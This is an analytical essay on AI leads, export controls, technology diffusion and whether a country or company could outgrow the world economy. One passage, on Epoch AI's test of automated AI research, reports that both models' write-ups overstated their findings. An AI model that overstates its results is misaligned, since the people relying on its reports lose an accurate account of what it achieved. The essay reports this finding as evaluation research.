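A leader that wants to keep its ideas secret could choose not to sell its technology, but it would have to depend on investors while its rivals grow. For example, two companies might each start out spending $10 billion a year on research. One sells its technology, and its budget doubles every year. The other keeps its technology secret and gets the same $10 billion from investors each year. After three years, the seller is spending $80 billion a year, eight times as much, and the other company's secrets would have to be very good to make up for the difference.

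Kokotajlo answered in 2019 that AI companies can go years without a profit, as Google's DeepMind had, and that the leader might need only a few years. This argument is weaker if, as in the world he was describing, AI makes the rest of the economy grow extremely fast, because investors who were rich at the start will soon be poor compared with the owners of companies that sell their products. A government has less of a problem because it can tax the growing economy to fund a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

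One compromise is to sell the use of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google has done for decades with its search engine. AI companies do this when they keep a model on their own computers and charge for answers, but distillation makes it less safe than it was for search. They can respond by delaying the sale of their best models or choosing who may buy them. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Anthropic's staff had a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Six weeks is a large addition to a lead of a few months.

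### Why chips are harder to copy

A follower that has learned all the leader's ideas still needs computers to use them. The United States restricts the sale to China of its most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. These export controls limit what a rival can do with the ideas it has, though they don't keep any ideas secret.

Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much computing power in 2026 as its American competitor Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory to rise from nearly 3 times to 9 times.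 Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia an overall advantage of about 100 times.

In November 2026 Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

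Comparing single sites makes the gap between the countries look larger than it is. On the national figures given earlier, China has received about 14% as much AI computing power as the United States since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) puts this at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's capacity, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

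That last forecast may already be out of date. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, wrote in late November 2026 that the US government and the American AI companies had moved that month to block smuggling, foreign rental and distillation.

Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is less reliable and poorly documented. DeepSeek reportedly plans a one-gigawatt data centre that would run on Huawei chips (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*), but it would not open until late 2027 at the earliest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States allowed the export of three million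 Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. So for the next few years, the controls probably slow China more than they help Huawei.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the gap in 2026 compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Some compare Chinese models with American ones. Others compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models that stay on their developers' computers. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

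Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January to May 2026, its researchers found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. They also applied a stricter test that required the open model to score higher. In October, they measured hacking ability separately, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, including some it does not publish. The blogger scaling01 estimated the gap for Kimi K3 on both Epoch AI's index and the Artificial Analysis index.

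| Follower | Tests | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May | Epoch AI's index | 4 (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | DeepSeek's choice | about 2 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's choice | about 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis index | 1 to 2 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July | Epoch AI's index | 4 to 5 | scaling01 |
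| Best open-weight models, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The followers do best on tests they could prepare for. On a published mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On an unpublished benchmark, about translating software from one programming language to another, they scored 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models?* shows the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Percentage differences also shrink when both models score close to 100%. These are reasons to be careful with the record-low gap of about 3% reported in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

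In May, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that only ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, and takes this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But Kimi K3 was still much worse at hacking, the ability Amodei was talking about.

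All the figures in the table measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. Kokotajlo's lead in time measures how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its announcement, roughly double the backward-looking gap. This estimate extrapolates trends over a short period, but the forward-looking gap is what matters to a leader wondering how much time it has.

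Four months is about 0.3 years, the bottom of Kokotajlo's original range. On his assumptions, a lead that short would be enough for dominance only if progress were a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

The gap has also been fairly steady. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The followers could be doing their own research as fast as the leaders, or they could be copying everything a few months late, in which case they would slow down if the leaders stopped the leaks. Benchmark scores look the same either way. The November restrictions, if Parekh is right about them, are a rough test, because a follower that mostly copied should fall further behind during 2027.

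### Whether automated research would lengthen leads

A company whose AI does research can use its lead to extend it. It can run more copies of a better model than its rivals can, and Epoch AI notes that this could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. In the toy model, this would mean that more of the leader's progress happens in-house. If the in-house share rose from 10% to 50%, a tenfold speed-up would increase a lead of 30 ideas to about 95, compared with 38 if the share stayed at 10%. The lead in time would still fall from 3 years to about one.

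The lead in time grows only if the leader's research speeds up more than the follower's, which could happen if only the leader had an AI researcher. Kokotajlo thought that a single company would probably get a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. The algebra above is less favourable to the company. If both sides speed up equally, a 30% share turns 30 ideas into about 60 after a tenfold speed-up and 120 after a hundredfold one. He could still be right if the company's share kept rising, or if 300 ideas is more than it needs.

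In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested how well models can invent new training methods. It let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match a recent human method they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. In an earlier experiment, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

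These tests cover only three research problems, and AI models improve quickly, so the results can't rule out a much larger effect within a year or two. In the tests, AI seemed better at running experiments than at interpreting the results. Faster experiments already favour whoever has the most chips, because AI companies use more of their computing power on experiments than on final training runs. But anyone, including the leader's rivals, can use a model that is on sale. The lead would lengthen most if a company built a much better AI researcher and kept it for itself, and outsiders might then struggle to tell how far ahead the company was.

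## Whether wealth goes to the inventor or to the widest user

Rivals in AI are usually less than a year behind, so a leader has little time to sell something nobody else can. Whether the leader still gets rich depends on whether most of the money from a new technology goes to the country that invents it or to the country that uses it most widely.

### Two theories of who gains

According to leading-sector theory, a country rises by monopolising innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. It sells goods that nobody else can make, earns unusually high profits, and spends some of them on staying ahead. The political scientist Daniel Drezner summed this up as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", quoted in a book review from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The usual examples are Britain's cotton mills and Germany's chemical works.

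Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, proposed a different theory in *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), which he turned into a book in 2024. He argues that a country gains most by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, wherever the technology came from. The theory is meant to explain how one great power gets ahead of the others in productivity and stays there.

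The two theories lead to different expectations about what a historian should find:

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains come | Early, while the industry is new | Decades later, after many industries have adopted the technology |
| What the winner does better | Inventing, and keeping rivals out | Adopting |
| Where growth happens | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
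| Institutions it needs | Top scientists and research laboratories | Training for large numbers of ordinary engineers |

A small productivity gain across many industries can add more to national output than a large gain in one small industry. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy doubles its productivity, output rises by about 2%. A technology that raises productivity by only 10%, but in industries that make up 60% of the economy, adds 6%. Leading-sector theorists can reply that the small industry also earns high profits abroad and that other industries adopt its methods. But this spillover is a kind of diffusion, so the more they rely on it, the closer they come to Ding's theory.

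Electricity shows why the gains can take so long. A typical nineteenth-century factory had one steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, but they often waited to do this until they needed a new building. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and didn't supply more than half until around 1920.

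### How the United States overtook Britain

In 1870 Britain was the richest of the great powers. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per head was 23% lower in the United States and 42% lower in Germany. By 1913 the United States was 8% ahead of Britain, and Germany was still 26% behind.

A leading-sector theorist would probably have expected Germany to come out ahead. William Perkin, an English student, made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German companies took over the industry, which was among the high-technology industries of the day. By 1913 Germany made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs. German chemists won five of the first thirteen Nobel Prizes in chemistry, and Americans won none. Siemens and AEG also made Germany a leading exporter of electrical equipment.

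Ding attributes the American success to the spread of machine tools, which are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal to a precise shape. With good enough tools, a factory can make parts so alike that any of them fits any copy of the product without being filed by hand. American gunmakers worked this way first. Makers of sewing machines, farm machinery and bicycles then adopted the same tools, often by hiring the same mechanics. The number of machine-tool users in the United States rose about sixteenfold, from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910, while the population grew fourfold.

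This needed many competent engineers and very few brilliant ones. Under the Morrill Act of 1862, the federal government gave the states land to pay for colleges that taught agriculture and "the mechanic arts". The United States was far behind Germany in chemical research, but it trained engineers in that field too. In 1888 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started a course in chemical engineering, and American engineers then applied the same basic processes to oil, paper, sugar and many other products.

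British engineers had built many of the earliest precision machine tools, but in the 1850s, after British officials toured American armouries, the government bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield. Most British manufacturers kept relying on skilled craftsmen, which was reasonable at the time because Britain had plenty of them and the United States did not. Britain was also slower than the United States to train mechanical engineers in large numbers.

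Electricity came too late to explain how the United States passed Britain, but it spread in the same way. In 1912 the United States generated more than twice as much electricity per head as Germany, despite the success of Siemens and AEG. Cars, which might have been an American leading sector, also came too late. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, when the United States was already ahead of Britain.

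The comparison with Germany is weaker than it looks, though. On Maddison's figures, output per head in Germany, which dominated dyes, grew by about 1.6% a year from 1870 to 1913, compared with 1.8% in the United States and 1.0% in Britain. Most of the gap between Germany and the United States in 1913 had already existed in 1870. Growth is easier for a country that starts further behind, but Germany's record was hardly a failure.

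Work by Stephen Broadberry, another economic historian, also casts doubt on machine tools as the main cause. He found that the United States overtook Britain mostly by moving workers out of farming and by becoming more productive in services. American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones in the middle of the century, and the ratio changed little afterwards. Better farm machinery may explain some of the movement out of farming, but Broadberry's result fits the general idea that growth came from many parts of the economy better than it fits Ding's choice of machine tools.

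### Britain's rise and Japan's failed challenge

Ding gives a similar account of Britain's own rise. Cotton was the standout new industry of the late eighteenth century, and British mills came to dominate the world market, but growth across the economy surged only later. Ding attributes that surge to the spread of cheap iron, which mechanics used to build machinery for many industries. Steam, the technology most people would name, had its largest effect on productivity after 1850, too late to explain how Britain took the lead. Britain also had an unusually large number of skilled mechanics, and from the 1820s many of them could attend night lectures at mechanics' institutes.

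In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said he was asking how technology made Britain a great power, assuming it was the main cause. He doesn't offer his answer as a full explanation of Britain's rise.

Japan is the most useful case because leading-sector theory predicts the wrong outcome there. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and made most of the world's memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to take the economic lead. But American companies adopted computers faster and in more industries, especially services. The gap in computer use widened in the 1990s, and Japan's productivity stopped catching up with America's. Ding argues that American universities had trained far more people in computer science and software. Japan also had a property and stock market crash in 1990–91, followed by a long banking crisis, which would have slowed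 its growth however its companies used computers.

### Objections to the theory

Ding chose only three cases, and their outcomes were already known. He also had to decide which technologies to count, and in his thesis he considers iron and steam both as possible leading sectors and as possible general-purpose technologies in Britain's rise. With this much freedom, a researcher could probably find something that spread widely in any country that did well. Growing economies also buy more machines, so some of the adoption may be a result of growth. The timing of growth is the best protection against these worries, because Ding had less freedom to choose it, and growth in Britain and the United States sped up long after the famous inventions. In his book, he also compares many countries statistically and finds a link between training in software engineering and computer use.

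Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) raised several more objections in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replied in the same issue of *Asia Policy*. Drezner, quoted above on leading sectors, now thinks that scholars have paid too much attention to them. But he finds the diffusion theory useful mainly in hindsight, since nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answered that patents give some warning. Researchers can count the fields whose patents mention a technology, and one that appears in many fields early on is a good candidate.

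Drezner also complained that the book leaves out politics, even though wide adoption always creates losers. Ding agreed that this needs more work. As a starting point, he suggested that spreading a technology benefits everyone a little, so nobody lobbies hard for it, whereas support for a single industry has a few obvious winners.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to specify beforehand which institutions spread a technology well, instead of inferring it from which countries succeeded. Ding conceded that he hadn't done this. He wrote that the institutions have ranged from night lectures to computer science degrees, but have always served to widen the supply of engineering skills. This is a fair description of the past, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because nearly every successful country has trained engineers somehow.

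The sharpest disagreement was about Japan. David Kang argued that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had too few people, whereas China could match total American output with a quarter of America's output per head. Ding replied that a great power needs efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer than China has. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. China's total output is now around 65% of America's.

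Ding puts Japan at 85% of US output per head and 71% of total US output. These figures are inconsistent, because Japan had half as many people and so would have had about 43% of total US output. The 71% makes sense only at market exchange rates, at a time when the yen was very strong. Adjusted for price differences, Japan's output never got much above 40% of the US level, while China's passed the US level about ten years ago. So Kang seems to be right that China is a more serious challenger in size than Japan was, and Ding is right that China remains far behind the United States in productivity.

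### Who uses AI in 2026

The historian Victor Seow asked in his review what counts as successful adoption, and by whose measure. Which country appears to be ahead in AI depends on the answers.

The most widely used figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymised data about use of its own software and adjusts for other devices and internet access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked the United States 21st in the world, behind France at 47.8% and Britain at 42.2%. The United States kept that rank in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

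| | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The second figure for the Emirates is from the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), which reported on Microsoft's data. IT之家 gives 70.1% again, probably repeating the previous quarter's number.

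China's position is much less clear. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that Microsoft estimated AI adoption in China at 15.4% in the first half of 2025, compared with 26.3% in the United States. But Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that China's official internet agency counted more than 700 million users by June 2026, over half the population. Growth explains only part of the difference, because the agency had already counted 515 million users in June 2025, when Microsoft's percentage implied about 150 million.

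Microsoft's number for China is probably much too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the data cover parts of China poorly, and many Chinese people use domestic apps on their phones. The official count could be too high if it includes people who tried a chatbot once. But if it is even roughly right, a larger share of people use AI in China than in the United States.

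Neither number quite measures what Ding's theory is about. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe in three months counts as a user just as much as a programmer who supervises ten AI agents all day. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) reports that 76% of users in the Chinese survey had AI answer questions, but only 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides. It also reports that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers were using AI by June 2026. This figure is closer to what the theory is about, but a factory with one AI camera on its assembly line may count the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

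Ding expected the United States to be better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because it has more software engineers and AI specialists in ordinary companies. The 2026 figures neither confirm this nor count strongly against it. The high rates in the Emirates and Singapore don't contradict his theory, which is about countries that are already great powers. Productivity data would test the theory, but if AI is anything like electricity, a clear difference between the two countries could take many years to appear.

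A leading-sector theorist would say that the United States is already winning, but that depends on which sector they mean. AI models are unlikely to earn lasting monopoly profits, because rivals catch up within months and Chinese companies let anyone download theirs. Making models downloadable also helps China compete for users abroad. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes a race between the two countries to get others to adopt their models, with DeepSeek gaining users in Africa. AI chips are more likely to earn lasting monopoly profits, because Nvidia's advantage over Huawei is large and may grow.

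Chips also make the two theories harder to separate. A factory that had bought a lathe could use it for decades, but every task an AI agent does takes computing power. A country without enough chips can't run agents throughout its economy, however many engineers it trains. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding criticised American policymakers for fixating on stopping innovations from leaking to China when they could win by adopting AI more widely. He has a good point about Chinese students, who add to the American supply of engineers. But limits on chip exports slow both invention and adoption in China, so a government that believed Ding's theory might also want them.

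### If AI could spread itself

Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own diffusion. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent might be able to study how a company works, rewrite its software and run the new system. The company might then not have to wait for a generation of engineers to learn how.

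A small model shows why this would matter. Suppose a leading country takes $T$ years to adopt a technology throughout its economy, at a steady pace. A follower starts $L$ years later but needs less time, by a fraction $s$. The follower draws level after $L/s$ years, and it finishes first if

$$sT > L$$

For a follower to finish first, the time it saves by adopting faster must be longer than the leader's head start. With a head start of six months and a leader's adoption time, $T$, of ten years, a follower that needs 10% less time draws level after five years and finishes first. If $T$ is one year, the same follower finishes almost five months after the leader. To win, it would have to adopt the technology in less than half the leader's time.

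When adoption takes decades, as it did in Ding's cases, a few months' head start hardly matters. If AI cut adoption time to a year or two, the head start would matter a great deal and the number of trained engineers much less. To keep its head start, the leader would also have to withhold its best models from foreign customers, because a follower that can buy them on the day of release has no delay.

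Programming is probably the field where AI is closest to spreading without the help of skilled people. Pull requests (proposed code changes) associated with AI agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, according to Microsoft. But American employers had about 4% more software developers that March than a year earlier, so AI had not yet made skilled people unnecessary even in programming. AI will probably spread more slowly in hospitals, power grids and courts, which need new equipment, legal permission and their users' trust.

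The diffusion theory could also fail if one company or country achieved runaway growth without needing the rest of the economy, or if AI mattered mostly for weapons, which can change the balance of power without raising productivity. The United Arab Emirates may be an early test of whether AI needs a large supply of engineers. It has the world's highest rate of AI use and far fewer engineers than the United States. If its productivity rose as fast as America's over the next few years, it would be hard to argue that a lack of skills was still holding other countries back.

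## Whether one country or company could outgrow all the others

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), AI researcher Tom Davidson asks whether AI could lead to one country producing nearly everything the world makes. By comparison, the United States overtook Britain by a modest margin. A country that outgrew all the others to this extent might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would go to war to prevent it.

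### How a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change, so an economy eight times as large as its neighbour's today will still be eight times as large in a century.

Under hyperbolic growth, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Davidson uses this formula:

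$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is the economy's starting size, $t$ is time, and $k$ sets how strongly size affects growth. At any moment the growth rate is $k$ times the economy's current size. If $k$ is 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% per period and an economy of size 1 at 1%. The gap then widens quickly:

| Periods | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
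| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

At period 50 the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe a real economy for a limited time.

The smaller economy takes 50 periods to reach size 2, where the larger one began, and it stays exactly 50 periods behind. Its delay never grows, but the leader gets more and more growth out of each period, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. If both economies follow the same path and the leader's output has been doubling at a steady pace over the length of the delay, the leader is larger by a factor of

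$$2^{L/D}$$

where $L$ is the delay and $D$ is the doubling time. Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50% larger when both grow at 3% a year, which puts it 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large.

AI leads are much shorter than 14 years. A country six months ahead of another would produce 99% of their combined output only if output doubled about every four weeks. If it doubled once a year, the leader's output would be only 1.4 times the other's. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether Davidson is right that industry and computing could eventually double within weeks.

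In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt the hyperbolic formula. He is writing about AI capability, but his point applies to factories too. Each round of improvement takes time, since someone has to build a machine before it can help build the next one. Unless the rounds keep getting shorter without limit, growth can't reach infinity by any particular date, however much each round adds. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up, settle into very fast exponential growth and eventually level off. In that case, the leader's relative advantage would stop growing once the doubling time stopped falling.

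### Why AGI might speed up growth, and why most economists doubt it

A country can invest its income in more machines, but it can't quickly make more workers to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If machines could do all the work, including physical work, this limit would mostly disappear. Twice as many machines could produce about twice as much, including twice as many new machines. If the machines also did research, each generation would be better than the one before, and growth would keep accelerating.

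In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, Davidson argued that a similar loop had operated for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The world economy's growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. The loop stopped around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AGI would restore it, because a country could again turn output into more workers.

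Some economists find this plausible. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the research and concluded that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled how progress in one field of research speeds up others. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere were enough to make growth infinite within six years.

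Most economists expect nothing like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists that ended in February 2026. They expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial work faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was only 3.5% a year. Their reasons included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and the fact that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%.

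The rapid scenario includes most of the technology that Davidson's argument needs, so the disagreement is mainly about how technology leads to growth. The economists' view has historical support, since electricity took decades to raise productivity. But 3.5% growth seems low for an economy whose robots can build more robots, given that the United States grew about that fast between 1992 and 2001 with ordinary computers. The economists were also far from certain, with a range for 2050 from 1% to 7%.

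### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson considers four objections to his own argument, starting with trade. Countries that trade with each other grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others without trading with them. Above that level it can also demand favourable terms, because it would outgrow them even without a deal.

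Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach half of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from a quarter to 73%. The same increase would take China from a fifth to two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries, and a small country can sell to a world many times its own size. A country that already produces a quarter of world output has fewer foreign customers relative to its output.

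An alliance would start closer to outgrowing the rest of the world than a single country would. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over 50% of world output.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. To make advanced chips, for example, the United States depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and would need years to learn to build them itself. Davidson replies that the leader could accept a temporary loss. If trade stopped and every country's output fell to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. An economy that doubles every year would recover from that fall in about 19 months. The leader could also separate its economy from the others gradually.

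This reply assumes that everyone loses equally. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two thirds of its output, while the others, who keep ASML, lose only one third of theirs. The leader's share would drop to 43%, and the others could outgrow it. So a leader would need either well over half of world output or the most important suppliers on its side.

### Copying and the fear of later splits

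Davidson's third objection is that the leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can copy them. Economists call the result catch-up growth. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that already existed. In the formula above, copying shortens the delay $L$, which limits the leader's advantage.

Davidson finds the objection about copying the strongest of the four. A determined country could absorb the loss of trade once and then recover, but copying continues for as long as the country sells anything abroad, and its companies have a strong incentive to sell. Suppose American companies have AGI. It can design a better robot, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials for building one are outside the United States. An American company therefore sells its AI's services to a German manufacturer, and both make money.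 The robots are now in Germany, where they help to build the next generation of robots.

The deal makes the United States richer but reduces its share of the future world economy, because German companies learn how to make the robots. The American company has no reason to take that loss into account. To stop such sales, the government would have to forbid thousands of profitable deals, knowing that Chinese companies might take the customers instead. Davidson thinks that probably only a small group that had seized power, or an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals, would do this. Export controls on chips are a first step towards such an alliance.

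The last objection resembles Bostrom's point about conspirators. If 51 of 100 equal owners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so the 51 might all prefer never to start. Davidson replies that people do take such risks, such as by joining a coup, and that AI might help the members make binding promises to stay together. He puts more weight on two other replies. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, might unite the 51 but not any smaller group within them. And within a single country, the government can stop a region or a company from breaking away.

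The reply about ideology is weaker than it looks, because allies who agree about democracy can still disagree over money. The reply about government works only while the government is stronger than the companies that own the AI.

### Claiming resources in space

Davidson's second argument is that a country could take resources nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Whoever captured the rest would have an economy far larger than anything possible on this planet.

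A temporary economic lead could matter even if each country took a share of space equal to its share of the world economy. Suppose the United States reached 90% of world output because it was ahead in technology. Technology would eventually approach its physical limits, other countries would catch up, and the American share would fall. But if the United States had meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, it could keep that share after its technological lead ended.

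The leader could outgrow the others this way only if it built industry in space before its lead ended, other countries failed to stop it despite having good reason to try, and its claims in space still held after they caught up. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, so the leader would have to break or rewrite the treaty, or find a way to use the resources without formally owning them.

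A country with, say, 60% of world output could use space to increase its share only if arriving first mattered more than being large. Davidson leaves this open. The answer probably depends again on the doubling time. If machines in space doubled every month, a country that started six months early would have 64 times as many as a follower that began with the same number. If they doubled every year, it would have only 1.4 times as many, and the two countries would have to share space.

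### Whether a company could do it

Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors.

It would then have to turn its advantage in thinking into physical capital, meaning factories, robots, power plants and other equipment. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. No company could buy half of that, so it would have to build machines that make more machines. In his example, the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up with its AI. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with

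$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512\text{ trillion}$$

which is more than everyone else has.

Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, so nine doublings would take about nine years. He later added that the company might have much better AI by the time it started building, which makes faster doubling more plausible. But the calculation holds everyone else's capital constant. If that capital also doubled once a year, it would reach about $670 trillion in nine months and the company would fall short.

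One advantage a company has over a country is that it can refuse deals that help its rivals. But it would be building an industrial base bigger than any government's, on land that governments control. Christiano's point about confiscation, described earlier, seems especially strong here, because the company would have to keep the government from intervening for the whole nine months while everyone could see the factories being built.

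### Kokotajlo's disagreement

Kokotajlo had earlier taken the view that leaks will speed up much less than research. In the comments on Davidson's essay, he extended this to copying in general. If the leader's economy moved at 100 times the normal speed, a new product would be obsolete before human engineers abroad worked out how to make it. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did the secret work. He thought that even a small country with a head start of months might outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

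Davidson asked why designing a product would speed up a hundredfold but copying it would not, when copying is easier. It turned out that Kokotajlo was assuming only the leader had superintelligence, while Davidson was assuming a German company could rent American AI or use somewhat worse Chinese AI.

Davidson then conceded that a six-month lead might be enormous during an extremely fast burst of AI progress, like having a thousand times as many researchers who also think faster and better. A German company with Chinese AI could well be too slow. But he expected the burst to end. Germany would then have AI about as good as anyone's and perhaps several years to catch up industrially. Kokotajlo expected the bursts in AI and industry to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the world's useful capital by the time the AI burst ended.

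They also disagreed about companies like ASML. Davidson thought ASML could wait six months and deal with the leader's rival, so the leader would have to offer it a large share of the profits. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent negotiator could get around this by buying ASML, hiring away its staff or paying its suppliers to switch sides. He compared robot factories in Germany to the mines, railways and plantations that Europeans once built across Africa and Asia without making the local people rich. Davidson replied that the German government could tax the factories, which few colonies could do.

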